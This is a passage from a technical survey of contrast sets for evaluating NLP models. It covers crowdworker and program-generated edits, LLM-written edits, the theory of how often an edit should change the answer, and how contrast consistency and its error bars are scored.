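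A model can also help people write better questions. In Bartolo and colleagues' experiment, workers had to write questions on which the model's answer scored an F1 of 40% or less. Their questions were more varied than SQuAD's and relied more on paraphrase, comparison and combining several facts. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged three in SQuAD but two in the questions written against RoBERTa, so word matching was less useful. An editor who never sees a model's answers has no such incentive to write harder questions, and may spend hours on edits that every model handles easily.

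People also did worse on the harder questions, with a human F1 of 78.5 on test questions written against BiDAF, an older and weaker model, and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from unclear questions or disputed answers.

As a compromise, Gardner and colleagues let editors try a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena are worth their time, but editors should stop consulting it once they begin writing the contrast set. This keeps the model from influencing the edits, but earlier models still influence the pivots from DROP and Quoref. Both datasets used models to reject easy questions, so their pivots lean towards those models' weaknesses.

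*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) proposes involving the tested model more closely. A language model writes a first batch of edits, the developers see where their own model fails, and human editors write more examples of the kind it fails on. This suits a developer who wants to repair one model, but for comparing several models it has the drawback that Phang and colleagues describe.

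### Release with the dataset

Gardner and colleagues want new datasets to include contrast sets from the start. If someone adds them later, researchers will already have designed models around the original test and drawn conclusions that may be wrong. Knowledge of existing models may also influence how that person writes the contrast sets. Dataset creators who publish a contrast set at the outset commit to what counts as success before they know how models will perform.

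Their own ten contrast sets don't meet this standard, since all the datasets were already public, and the film reviews dated from 2011. They still consider a late contrast set better than the original test alone.

Waiting to write a contrast set also has an advantage, because some shortcuts become known only after people have studied the dataset. By 2020, Gardner and colleagues knew of the event-order pattern in DROP and aimed many of their edits at it. Editors working in 2019, when DROP came out, might not have thought of it. Authors with enough resources could publish one contrast set with the dataset and another a year or two later.

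### No matching sets for training

The experts wrote contrast sets only for testing, and the models they tested had trained on the original training data. If the same editors also wrote training examples, a model could learn their habits. For example, if they always created a "no" question in BoolQ by asking about a person the paragraph doesn't mention, as with George Washington and the White House, a model could learn that a name missing from the paragraph means "no". The contrast set would then have the same weakness as a held-out test. This risk is greater when there are few editors, and only two people wrote all the ROPES edits.

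*AutoCAD* (2022), which presents a method for automatically generating edited training data, notes that manual rewriting is slow and expensive, and that edits with too little variety can strengthen existing shortcuts or add new ones.

Training on edited examples can make a model better. Wu and colleagues trained one sentiment model on 6,000 ordinary examples and another on 4,000 ordinary and 2,000 machine-edited ones. On new examples from the original dataset, the two did about equally well, with 92.9% and 92.7% correct. On two collections of tweets, the model trained with edited examples did better, at 90.7% against 88.9% and 86.4% against 84.8%. Keeping edited examples out of training may therefore lose a useful benefit. A developer can get this benefit and still have an independent test by training on edits from one source and testing on contrast sets written by people who had no part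 in making those edits.

Gardner and colleagues list ROPES among the datasets whose creators deliberately collected contrasting examples for training. The model they tested on ROPES had therefore seen contrasts of this general kind, but not the experts' edits.

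## Contrast sets written by crowdworkers and by programs

A dataset's creators can edit a few hundred test examples themselves, but hardly tens of thousands. Crowdworkers and programs can produce many more, but more of the labels may be wrong and the edits may be less varied. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built the reading-comprehension dataset *CONDAQA* from crowdworkers' edits. Its 14,182 questions test whether a model understands negation.

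### CondaQA

The researchers collected Wikipedia passages containing a negation cue, such as "no", "in the absence of" or the prefix "il-" in "illegal". Each worker chose one of ten passages and rewrote its negated statement in three ways. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a musician named Parsons owned, "with the exception of a guitar and a prized Jaguar automobile".

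- A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning but removes the cue, for example by writing that only the guitar and the Jaguar survived.
- A scope edit keeps the cue but changes what it applies to. In the edited passage, the fire destroys the guitar too, and a car is the only exception.
- An affirmative edit undoes the negation, so that the fire destroys both.

The worker then wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for the original passage and each edited one. One question is whether Parsons could use his guitar after the fire. The answer is "yes" for the original and the paraphrase, and "no" for the other two versions.

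All 36 workers had passed a test on the instructions. They earned $8 for a task that took less than half an hour on average, plus bonuses for creative questions. The researchers also gave them more than 15 rounds of feedback over about seven months, which is more training than is usual in crowdsourcing.

Five verifiers then answered every question in the development and test sets, and the researchers kept the examples on which at least four agreed. Few "don't know" answers passed this filter, so the researchers checked the rejected ones themselves and restored some. In the end they discarded 1,430 examples, about one in seven.

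Affirmative edits changed the answers to 77.7% of the questions, and scope edits changed 70.6%. An edit doesn't change the answer to a question that depends on another part of the statement. For example, Parsons still has a car after the scope edit above.

Edited passages might also differ in style from Wikipedia's, and a model could use the difference to guess the answer. Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT to tell which of the four versions a passage was. It was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for always naming the most common version. It did best at telling originals from affirmative edits (63.3%), which is unsurprising, since those edits remove the negation cue. However, the type of edit was of little help in answering the questions. A model trained on the question and the type of edit, without the passage, scored 53.9%, against 52.3% for a model given only the question.

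The best model in 2022 was a three-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA-v2, which its developers had already trained on 20 other question-answering datasets. The last four columns give its consistency, first over all four versions of a passage and then over the original and one edit.

| Score (%) | Accuracy | All four versions | Paraphrase | Scope | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 47.75 | 1.35 | 51.50 | 16.48 | 8.71 |
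| UnifiedQA-v2, not trained on CondaQA | 69.41 | 34.91 | 70.71 | 47.94 | 49.74 |
| UnifiedQA-v2, trained on CondaQA | 73.26 | 42.18 | 72.80 | 55.68 | 57.22 |
| Humans | 91.94 | 81.58 | 93.65 | 86.49 | 88.22 |

CondaQA includes training examples edited in the same way, so a model could have learned the workers' habits, but training on them raised accuracy by less than four points and consistency by about seven. The trained model's main weakness was failing to change its answer when an edit changed the correct one. Among questions it answered correctly for the original passage, it was right for 91.0% of scope edits that did not change the answer, but for only 63.2% of those that did.

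Crowdworkers can therefore write valid edits, at least with this much supervision and a filter afterwards. The researchers made the job easier by deciding in advance what to vary. It is easier for a worker to learn three ways to rewrite a negated sentence than to learn to judge, as an expert would, which differences matter in a whole dataset.

### Break, Perturb, Build

In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) used a program instead of human editors. The program changes a question, such as "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?", and leaves the passage unchanged.

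1. **Decompose the question.** A language model, fine-tuned on about 23,800 questions paired with their reasoning steps, splits it into three: find when Hughes-Donahue Gallery opened, find when Art Euphoric opened, and pick the earlier.
2. **Alter a step.** A rule replaces the last step with "the difference of #1 and #2", where the numbers stand for the results of the first two steps.
3. **Regenerate the question.** A second model, trained to turn steps into questions, writes "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"
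4. **Compute the answer.** A reading model looks up the two dates in the passage, and the program subtracts one from the other.

The first three steps do not use the passage, which can lead to errors. The new question makes sense only if Hughes-Donahue Gallery is the older of the two.

The program has six rules. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the results. Three workers judged each example, and the majority decided. The last two columns show the percentage they accepted.

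| Rule | Example | Source of the new answer | DROP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | How many teams did the league start with? → Did it start with more than two? | Old answer, compared with the number | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Reverse a comparison | Which group is smaller? → Which is larger? | The other candidate | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Reverse the arithmetic | How many more Hindi than Kannada speakers? → How many in total? | Two numbers in the passage that yield the old answer | 79.6 | – |
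| Change "both" to "neither" | Do both plants include tree-like species? → Do neither? | "No", if the old answer was "yes" | – | 97.6 |
| Remove a step | How many adults, excluding seniors? → How many adults? | Reading model | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Change the last step | Which gallery came first? → How many years apart? | Reading model | 55.1 | 84.5 |

Geva and colleagues applied the program to the development sets of DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC. HotpotQA questions combine facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs, and IIRC questions need information from beyond the main passage.

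| | DROP | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | 61,231 | 8,488 | 2,450 |
| Original questions with at least one edit (%) | 63.5 | 70.2 | 45.1 |
| Answers that needed the reading model (%) | 5.8 | 61.8 | 22.5 |
| Valid examples in the checked sample (%) | 85 | 89 | 90.3 |

The DROP edits are less varied than their total suggests, because 92% of them only add a yes/no comparison. The checked sample had a much smaller share of these, so its 85% doesn't describe the whole set. Weighting each rule by how often the program used it gives about 96% for all the DROP edits and about 83% for those that are not yes/no questions.

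Scores fell sharply on the edited questions. TASE, a model with special components for DROP's counting and arithmetic, had an F1 of 83.5 on the original development set. It scored 65.9 on edited questions that the workers had accepted and 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of rules. Both of these scores leave out the yes/no questions, which TASE was not built to answer. About a third of the fall on the unchecked sample came from faulty examples. For a model trained on HotpotQA, the corresponding scores were 82.2, 58.1 and 54.5, so faulty examples explain much less of the fall. UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on IIRC, lost only five points on the accepted questions, from 50.2 to 45.1.

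Geva and colleagues conclude that researchers can use unchecked sets to test robustness because models' scores fall so much on them. That seems right if the aim is only to find out whether a model has a weakness, but someone has to check the examples to measure how large the weakness is.

Checking saves less labour than the time per worker suggests. A worker took a median of 31 seconds to check each example, which Geva and colleagues put at roughly a tenth of the time it takes to write one by hand. But three workers checked each example, for a total of about a minute and a half, while the experts had spent only about a minute on each of their DROP edits.

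Adding the program's edits to the training data helped models with other edits by the same program but made little difference on edits by experts. TASE's F1 on the program's edited DROP questions rose from 54.8 to 66.5, and the HotpotQA model's F1 on edited HotpotQA questions rose from 49.9 to 81.9. Scores on the original development sets hardly changed. On the experts' contrast set for DROP, TASE improved only from 60.4 to 61.1, and UnifiedQA fell from 30.0 to 29.6.

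### The circularity problem

A program that could label any edit correctly would have to understand the passage, which is the ability the contrast set is meant to test. A program without that ability will add some wrong gold labels, and a model that makes the same mistakes will be scored as correct.

*AutoCAD* shows how this can happen. Its system generates an edit for an intended label and keeps it only if a classifier trained on the original dataset predicts the same label. If the classifier has learned from SNLI that "sleeping" signals a contradiction, it will probably reject a correct entailment example containing that word. AutoCAD produces training data, but in a test set, the same filter would remove the examples that best expose the shortcut.

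Geva and colleagues partly avoid the problem by working from the original gold answer. If a person has already established that Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded first, the program can answer "Which gallery was founded last?" with Art Euphoric, without finding either date.

When no such rule applies, the reading model answers each step separately, which is easier than answering the whole question, but it can still be wrong. The DROP results depend on this model more than the 5.8% in the table reflects. Excluding the yes/no questions, about 70% of the edited examples come from the two rules that need it. The reading model and TASE are also both versions of RoBERTa, so they may share some weaknesses.

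When the program can't compute an answer, it can set a constraint on it instead. For example, if it changes a question about the difference between two populations into one about their sum, the new answer can't be smaller than the old one. A model's answer is certainly wrong if it violates the constraint, and may be wrong even if it doesn't. The program generated 3,323 constraints for DROP. Including them lowered TASE's consistency only from 35.7% to 33.7%, but they also suggested that UnifiedQA was biased towards small numbers before it was fine-tuned on DROP, since it satisfied 83% of the constraints that set an upper limit and 67.4% of those that set a lower one.

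### Edits written by language models

A language model can rewrite a passage or question more freely than a fixed set of rules can. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write the kinds of edit found in CondaQA and in the experts' contrast set for DROP.

Instructions meant for people worked badly as prompts. Given CondaQA's full instructions, the model produced no valid scope edit in 16 attempts. The researchers needed ten versions of the prompt to reach 88.6% validity. In the final version, the model first identified what the cue negated and wrote a question with that as its answer. It then changed the sentence so the question had a different answer.

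With the final prompts, one of the researchers judged 98.2% of the affirmative edits and 96.5% of the paraphrases valid. For DROP, the rates were 86% for edits that changed the order of events and 65% for those that added a reasoning step to a question. An edit was valid if it did what its type requires, whereas the workers who checked the output of Break, Perturb, Build judged whether an example was correct.

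Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare the model's edits with the human ones, shown in random order. The table shows the percentage of edits they considered valid. The last column gives one author's verdict on the same model-written edits.

| Type of edit | Model-written | Human-written | Model-written, judged by an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 77.4 | 64.5 | 90.3 |
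| Scope | 64.5 | 61.3 | 87.1 |
| Affirmative | 83.9 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| Added reasoning step (DROP) | 78.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 |

Each percentage is based on only 31 or 32 edits, so the model and the human writers differ by one or two edits, except on the paraphrases. The choice of judge mattered more. The author accepted many more of the CondaQA edits than the 16 researchers did, and far fewer of the DROP edits. A validity rate from a single judge could easily be off by ten points or more.

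The gold answers in this study came from people, not from GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers paid 59 people $1,744 for 1,242 answers, and kept a question if at least two of three people agreed. This avoids the circularity of testing a model against its own labels, but people still do the expensive part of the work. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2024, and newer models may well write and label edits more reliably, but a contrast set labelled by the best available model still can't reveal that model's own errors.

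Another option is to choose the new answer before making the edit. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAG-Stress* to study whether models give up a correct answer when a document contradicts it. They picked a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as another city, and changed one statement in the passage to support it. Choosing the answer first doesn't guarantee a correct label. Annotators checked 1,000 of these edits, from three general question-answering datasets and from medical exams in two languages, and found that 94.6% supported the new answer. The edits also had to be fluent, keep the relation the question asks about, and leave no trace of the old answer, and 88.1% met all four criteria. HotpotQA had the lowest overall rate, at 86.0%.

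In longer texts, keeping an edit small can be harder than achieving its intended effect. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited research papers to make their arguments unsound. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits they checked had this effect, but only 79.4% were minimal.

For reading comprehension, most of these rates lie between 85% and 98%. Crowdworkers' unchecked work was not clearly better, since CondaQA had to discard about one example in seven. The criteria differ too much for a ranking. Even 88% validity is a problem for measuring consistency, because one wrong label invalidates a whole contrast set. If each of three edits independently has an 88% chance of being valid, all three are valid in only 68% (0.88³) of sets, so a perfect reader would fail about a third of the sets.

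Valid edits can also be too easy. Gill and colleagues tested five models on DROP questions paired with versions that had an added reasoning step. They scored each model by the percentage of pairs in which it answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Human-written pairs | Model-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 28 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 60 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 30 |
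| Qwen2.5 72B | 22 | 44 |

Part of the gap is due to the starting questions, which GPT-4-Turbo also wrote and which were easier too. The researchers also removed ambiguous questions from the model-written set. With only 50 model-written pairs, each score has a standard error of up to seven points, but four of the five models gained at least 16 points. The choice of writer also affected the ranking on CondaQA, where Llama was the most consistent of the five models on the human-written sets and the least consistent on the model-written ones.

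The model-written CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that strict prompts and filters may have made the edits more valid but also easier. They recommend language models for large numbers of simple checks and human writers for tests of difficult or unusual cases.

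## How often an edit should change the answer

The experts who wrote the ten contrast sets followed no common rule about how often an edit should change the correct answer. Every edit changed the answer in the set for IMDb, a collection of film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative, but many of the new BoolQ questions kept the old answer. In 2021 Matt Gardner, who had led the contrast-set project, and six co-authors developed a theory under which about half of the edits should change the answer. Other researchers dispute the theory's assumption about single words.

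### Competency problems

The 2021 team call a task a competency problem if no single word, taken alone, makes one label more likely than another. With two labels, such as "yes" and "no", this means that

p(y | x_i) = 0.5

for every word i, where y is one of the labels and x_i means that the word occurs in the text. With three labels, the probability is 1/3.

They think language understanding has this form because context can reverse what any word suggests. "Amazing" mostly occurs in praise, but negation or sarcasm can turn it into a complaint. A model that labels every review containing "amazing" as positive is accurate only where such contexts are rare. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that their frequency differs between collections of text. The model may therefore fail on a new collection.

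Words that don't predict the label individually can still determine it together. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy dataset of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label and so predicts nothing alone, but a reader can easily label all four reviews.

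### How biased collection produces artifacts

Suppose that fairly collected questions containing a certain word would have the answer "yes" half the time. A crowdworker who thinks of such a question with the answer "no" rejects it with probability r, perhaps because it sounds odd, and keeps all the others. Out of every two questions, one "yes" and on average 1 − r of a "no" survive, so

p(yes | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

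If r = 0.5, two thirds of the questions with this word have the answer "yes". Workers don't have to reject questions consciously, since r can stand for any habit that makes one combination of word and answer rarer. If workers have different habits, their biases partly cancel out, but biases that come from shared instructions do not.

To find such words in a dataset, the 2021 team use a z-test, which compares a word's deviation from 0.5 with the variation expected by chance:

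z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n),

where n is the number of examples containing the word and p̂ is the share of them with the answer "yes". An unbiased word has a z beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. Putting 1/(2 − r) in place of p̂ gives z = √n · r/(2 − r), so the same bias yields a larger z in a larger dataset.

| Rejection probability r | Share of "yes" with the word (%) | Examples needed for z = 2 |
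|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 1,444 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 158,404 |

With more data, a researcher can distinguish smaller biases from chance, and a model can learn them in training, even though the workers are no more biased. In a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words deviated significantly than in the whole dataset. When a researcher tests many words, the z threshold has to be stricter than 2, because a threshold of 2 would flag about 5% of unbiased words by chance, or 1,400 out of 28,000. For SNLI, the 2021 team divided a significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which gives a z threshold of about 5.

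The test also detects common words that are only slightly associated with a label. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to". To see whether models use such words, the team gave them one-word inputs. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most associated with it than for the 50 least associated. For RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. This fits the theory, although the two datasets had different models, and a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

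### Edit sensitivity and Proposition 1

The team then asked whether edits can remove these biases. An editor draws an example at random, changes it and writes down the new label. Two quantities describe the result for each word in the edited texts:

- **Edit sensitivity (s)** is the probability that the edit changed the label, given that the edited text contains the word.
- **The insertion probability (e)** is the probability that the edit added the word, given that the edited text contains it.

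Proposition 1 assumes that the occurrence of each word, its s and its e are independent of one another and of those of every other word. The edited examples then satisfy p(y | x_i) = 0.5 if and only if r = 0, s = 1/2 or e = 1. The algebra behind it comes down to one product:

p(yes | word) − 0.5 after editing = (1 − e) · (1 − 2s) · r / (2(2 − r)).

The last factor is the word's deviation before editing. Each of the three conditions makes one factor zero. If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. If e = 1, every occurrence of the word is new, which editors cannot arrange for all the words in a language. The only practical option is to change the label half the time.

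The first published version of the proposition had a different condition, (1 + e)/s = 2. The team corrected it after Sarthak Jain found an error in the proof. The advice stayed much the same, because e is close to zero when an editor changes only a few words, and the old condition then also gives s ≈ 1/2.

In an example with r = 0.5, 300 original questions contain some word, and the answer is "yes" for 200 of them and "no" for 100. Editors write one new version of each question, keeping the word. The table shows the expected numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

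| Edits that change the answer | Edited questions (yes / no) | Originals and edits together (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 / 100 | 400 / 200 |
| 42.9% | 157 / 143 | 357 / 243 |
| Half | 150 / 150 | 350 / 250 |
| All | 100 / 200 | 300 / 300 |

If every edit changes the answer, the edited questions have the opposite artifact, and a word that predicted "yes" in the original questions predicts "no" equally well in the edited ones.

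The last column qualifies the advice because Proposition 1 covers only the edited examples. If the originals stay in the dataset, with one edit each, always changing the answer balances every word the editors left in place. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) applies this idea to training data. Its ideal edit always reverses the label and changes only the features that should affect it, which breaks the link between the label and all other features.

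### The check on BoolQ and IMDb

The 2021 team applied the z-test to two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity of the words was 0.429, close to the recommended half, but it varied widely (mean 0.348, standard deviation 0.274). Many words in the original questions were significantly associated with "yes", while almost none in the edited questions were significantly associated with either answer. In IMDb, edit sensitivity was 1.00 for every word, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

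The result agrees with the theory but is weaker support than it seems. The answer is "yes" for 62% of BoolQ questions, so even a word unrelated to the answer occurs with "yes" about 62% of the time, and the test flags it once it occurs in about 70 questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more even mix of answers. Eisenstein notes that requiring each word to be independent of the answer, instead of requiring a probability of 0.5, avoids this problem. The edited set also has only 339 questions, and a word that occurs in 50 of them passes the test with any share of "yes" between 36% and 64%.

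The IMDb edits also break the independence assumption. To reverse the sentiment, Gardner and colleagues replaced "the greatest film" with "the most horrendous film" in one review and "quite sick" with "quite happy" in another. The editor inserts "happy" because the new label is positive, so the word still predicts a positive review after editing. Changing only half of the labels would not have prevented this.

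An edit sensitivity of exactly one half can even create an artifact. Suppose that "never" occurs in 100 edited questions. In 50, the editor added it to turn a "yes" into a "no". The other 50 already contained it, and their answers, half "yes" and half "no", stayed the same. The edits changed half of the 100 answers, but 75 answers are now "no". The 2021 team accept that no human editor can meet their independence assumptions, and offer the result as a guideline. Editors should change the label about half the time, vary the words they use to do it, and check the edited data for artifacts as they go.

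### What the share means for a test

The half rule is meant to produce data without artifacts, whereas a contrast set has to keep the misleading cues of the original. In the example with 300 questions, a model that answers "yes" whenever the word appears scores 66.7% on the originals. It scores 50% on the edited questions if half of the answers change and 33.3% if all of them do. The model is equally bad either way, so part of the difference in scores between two contrast sets may reflect only how often their editors changed the answer.

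The best reason for a test to include edits that leave the answer unchanged is to catch models that change their answer after any edit. These edits should be about as extensive as those that do change the answer, or a model could pass by switching its answer only after large edits.

Label-changing edits are still essential, because a random sample hardly ever contains two nearly identical texts with different labels. For example, 20 yes/no features give about a million possible inputs, so in a random sample of 1,000, only about 2% of the examples will have a neighbour in the sample that differs in one feature. Such a sample doesn't determine how often a small change reverses the label, and a learning method that prefers simple rules will tend to learn a rule under which small changes rarely reverse it.

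### Which correlations are spurious

The 2021 team consider every correlation between a single word and a label spurious in a language-understanding task. In statistics, the term is usually narrower and means that neither variable causes the other. Few machine-learning researchers use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, the papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or is not one a person would use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

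Eisenstein objects that word counts cannot show which correlations are a problem. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism.

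He makes the point precisely with a small artificial grammar that produces sentences about food. If 70% of the sentences about pizza are positive, "pizza" predicts the label, although changing the food never changes the label. If half of the positive and half of the negative sentences contain a negation, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone predicts the label, although removing "isn't" from "isn't delicious" reverses it. Such an even balance is unrealistic. If people negate only a tenth of both their positive and their negative sentences, 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive, even when the annotators have made no mistakes.

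*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes spurious features by two probabilities. For a word in a text with a given label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the given label. Both are low for a film title such as "Titanic". "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with the words around it.

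An editor writing a contrast set has to know what role a word plays before choosing an edit. Replacing "Titanic" with another title tests whether the model ignores the title, as it should. Replacing "not" changes the correct label, and a model that relies on "not" alone may change its answer too and pass. To detect this reliance, the editor has to keep "not" and reverse the label by changing something else, which may introduce a new difficulty.

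Joshi and colleagues show how much the new material can matter. They tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence does not entail the second. It got 93.6% of the pairs from MultiNLI, its training dataset, right, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set written to expose reliance on shared words. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the low score does not prove that the model relied on shared words alone.

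The 2021 team also allow exceptions. They applied their test to parsing, with verb-preposition pairs as the features. Many of the pairs in the experts' contrast set correlate with one attachment, which may explain the parser's errors there. But they do not count "have" followed by "of" as an artifact, because that strong correlation reflects English grammar: a phrase with "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic usage.

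### Whether balancing can work

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that any single word can mislead a model, but conclude that balancing single words is not enough. In their toy dataset, a model can get every training example right by memorising pairs of words. It then wrongly labels "not very good" as positive because it has memorised "very good" as positive. Balancing pairs as well would still leave longer combinations to memorise, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

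They also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because readers need default assumptions when a text leaves something out. For example, someone asked who the US president is will name the current one if the question gives no date. A dataset in which no answer is more likely than another would make a model less likely to learn such defaults.

Removing some correlations can still help. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) generated new inference examples and used the z-test to filter out those with strongly biased features, including single words, pairs of words and sentence length. A BERT model trained on the filtered version of SNLI scored 82.8% on a harder test designed to exclude cues in the hypothesis, compared with 80.3% after ordinary training. On the ordinary test, it scored 88.1%, compared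 with 90.5% after ordinary training.

These objections to balancing apply mainly to training data. A contrast set can be perfectly balanced without limiting what a model learns, since the model is not trained on it. It can also contain examples in which the passage overrides a default, as when MC-TACO's editors gave the heavy drinker healthy habits. But balancing the words does not guarantee that a test is free of shortcuts. The event-order pattern in DROP does not depend on any particular word, and swapping two dates changes the answer while keeping the count of every word in the passage the same.

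## How contrast consistency is scored

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every example correctly. This includes the pivot, which is the original question, so a model fails a set if it gets all the edited examples right but the pivot wrong. The contrast-set accuracy that Gardner and colleagues report covers only the edited examples.

In DROP, Quoref and ROPES, the F1 cut-off of 0.8 for a correct answer means that a model's contrast consistency can be much lower than its average F1. If every answer had an F1 of 0.75, the average would be 0.75 and the consistency zero. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang et al., 2021) avoids the cut-off by giving each group of similar examples the score of its worst answer, so the same model would score 0.75. The two methods agree when every answer is simply right or wrong.

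### Consistency and accuracy in a pair

The simplest contrast set is a pair, one pivot and one edit. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide pairs into three groups: both answers right (R), both wrong (D) and exactly one right (U). These shares add up to 1. Let A₀ be the accuracy on pivots and A₁ the accuracy on edits. A pair with two right answers adds to both accuracies and a pair with one right answer adds to only one of them, so

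A₀ + A₁ = 2R + U.

Since U = 1 − R − D, this gives

R = A₀ + A₁ − 1 + D.

Consistency equals the sum of the two accuracies, minus 1, plus the share of pairs in which the model gets both questions wrong. The equation holds for any pairs, but it is easiest to interpret when the two correct answers are "yes" and "no". A model that gives the same answer to both questions then gets exactly one right. A model gets both wrong only if it swaps the two answers.

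Suppose a model always gives both members of a pair the same answer, and so gets exactly one of them right. Its overall accuracy is 50%, but its consistency is zero because it never gets both right. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports a similar result from a test using pairs of conversations in which the currently valid value differs. The model Qwen-7B-IT picked the right value 43.4% of the time, but did so for both conversations in only 2.7% of pairs.

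Without D, the two accuracies only set limits on consistency, which is at least A₀ + A₁ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the lower of the two accuracies. Jiang and Zhai tested models on equivalent descriptions of the order of a row of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini's accuracy was similar on the original descriptions (70.0%) and the reworded ones (72.0%), but it got both right in only 54.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.9%.

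The equation also explains the sentence parser's result in the 2020 experiments. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 97 of the 150 original sentences and 69 of the edited ones, and it got both right in 26 pairs. It therefore got both wrong in 10 pairs and exactly one right in 114. Because each phrase had only two plausible attachments, the parser chose the same kind of attachment for both sentences in 76% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues explain that, after words such as "demanded talks with", it favored one attachment largely regardless of what followed.

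### The size and number of sets

A larger set is harder to pass. Someone who guesses "yes" or "no" at random passes a pair 25% of the time. A typical BoolQ set has about six questions, counting the pivot, and random guessing passes a set that size 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). Even a model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, passes only 53% of such sets.

Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, measured this effect on questions about photographs. Their program replaced an object or a relation in each question, for example by changing "fence" to "wall" in a question about whether there was a fence near a puddle. As the number of edits grew, the model LXMERT's accuracy on them stayed about the same, but its consistency fell.

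| Maximum edits per question | Accuracy on edits (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 67 | 51.1 |
| 5 | 67 | 46.1 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every test result to show how precise the score is. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The model tested on BoolQ passed 59% of the 70 contrast sets, which gives a margin of between 11 and 12 points, so its true consistency could plausibly be from 47% to 70%.

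Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this method makes intervals too narrow when a test is small. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0% or above 100%. For BoolQ the choice hardly matters because the score is near the middle of the scale, and the Wilson interval also runs from about 47% to 70%.

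Miller recommends comparing two models question by question on the same sets. This can be more precise than comparing their separate scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If two models each pass about 59% of the BoolQ sets and their results are uncorrelated, the margin of error on the difference is 16 points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to between 11 and 12 points. A contrast set of this size is still too small to detect a five-point difference between models, though it can detect a large one.

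Scores from different datasets are comparable only if several things match:

- the number of examples in each set
- the chance of guessing an answer
- the rule for counting an answer as correct
- the share of edits that change the answer
- the difficulty of the edits themselves.

Comparisons between datasets should also use the same model. Gardner and colleagues tested different models on different datasets, and they warn against comparing the scores directly. DROP and Quoref are fairly comparable, since they average 2.5 and 2.7 examples per set and use the same F1 rule, but the models and the kinds of edit differed. A researcher could compare two datasets by testing one model on both and drawing one edit at random from each set, so that every set becomes a pair. This removes the effect of set size, but not the other differences. Ranking several models on one contrast set is much safer than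 comparing scores across datasets.

### Relative consistency

An accurate model will pass more sets than an inaccurate one even if its errors fall at random. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) propose accounting for this with relative consistency, which compares a model's consistency with the values possible for an equally accurate model.

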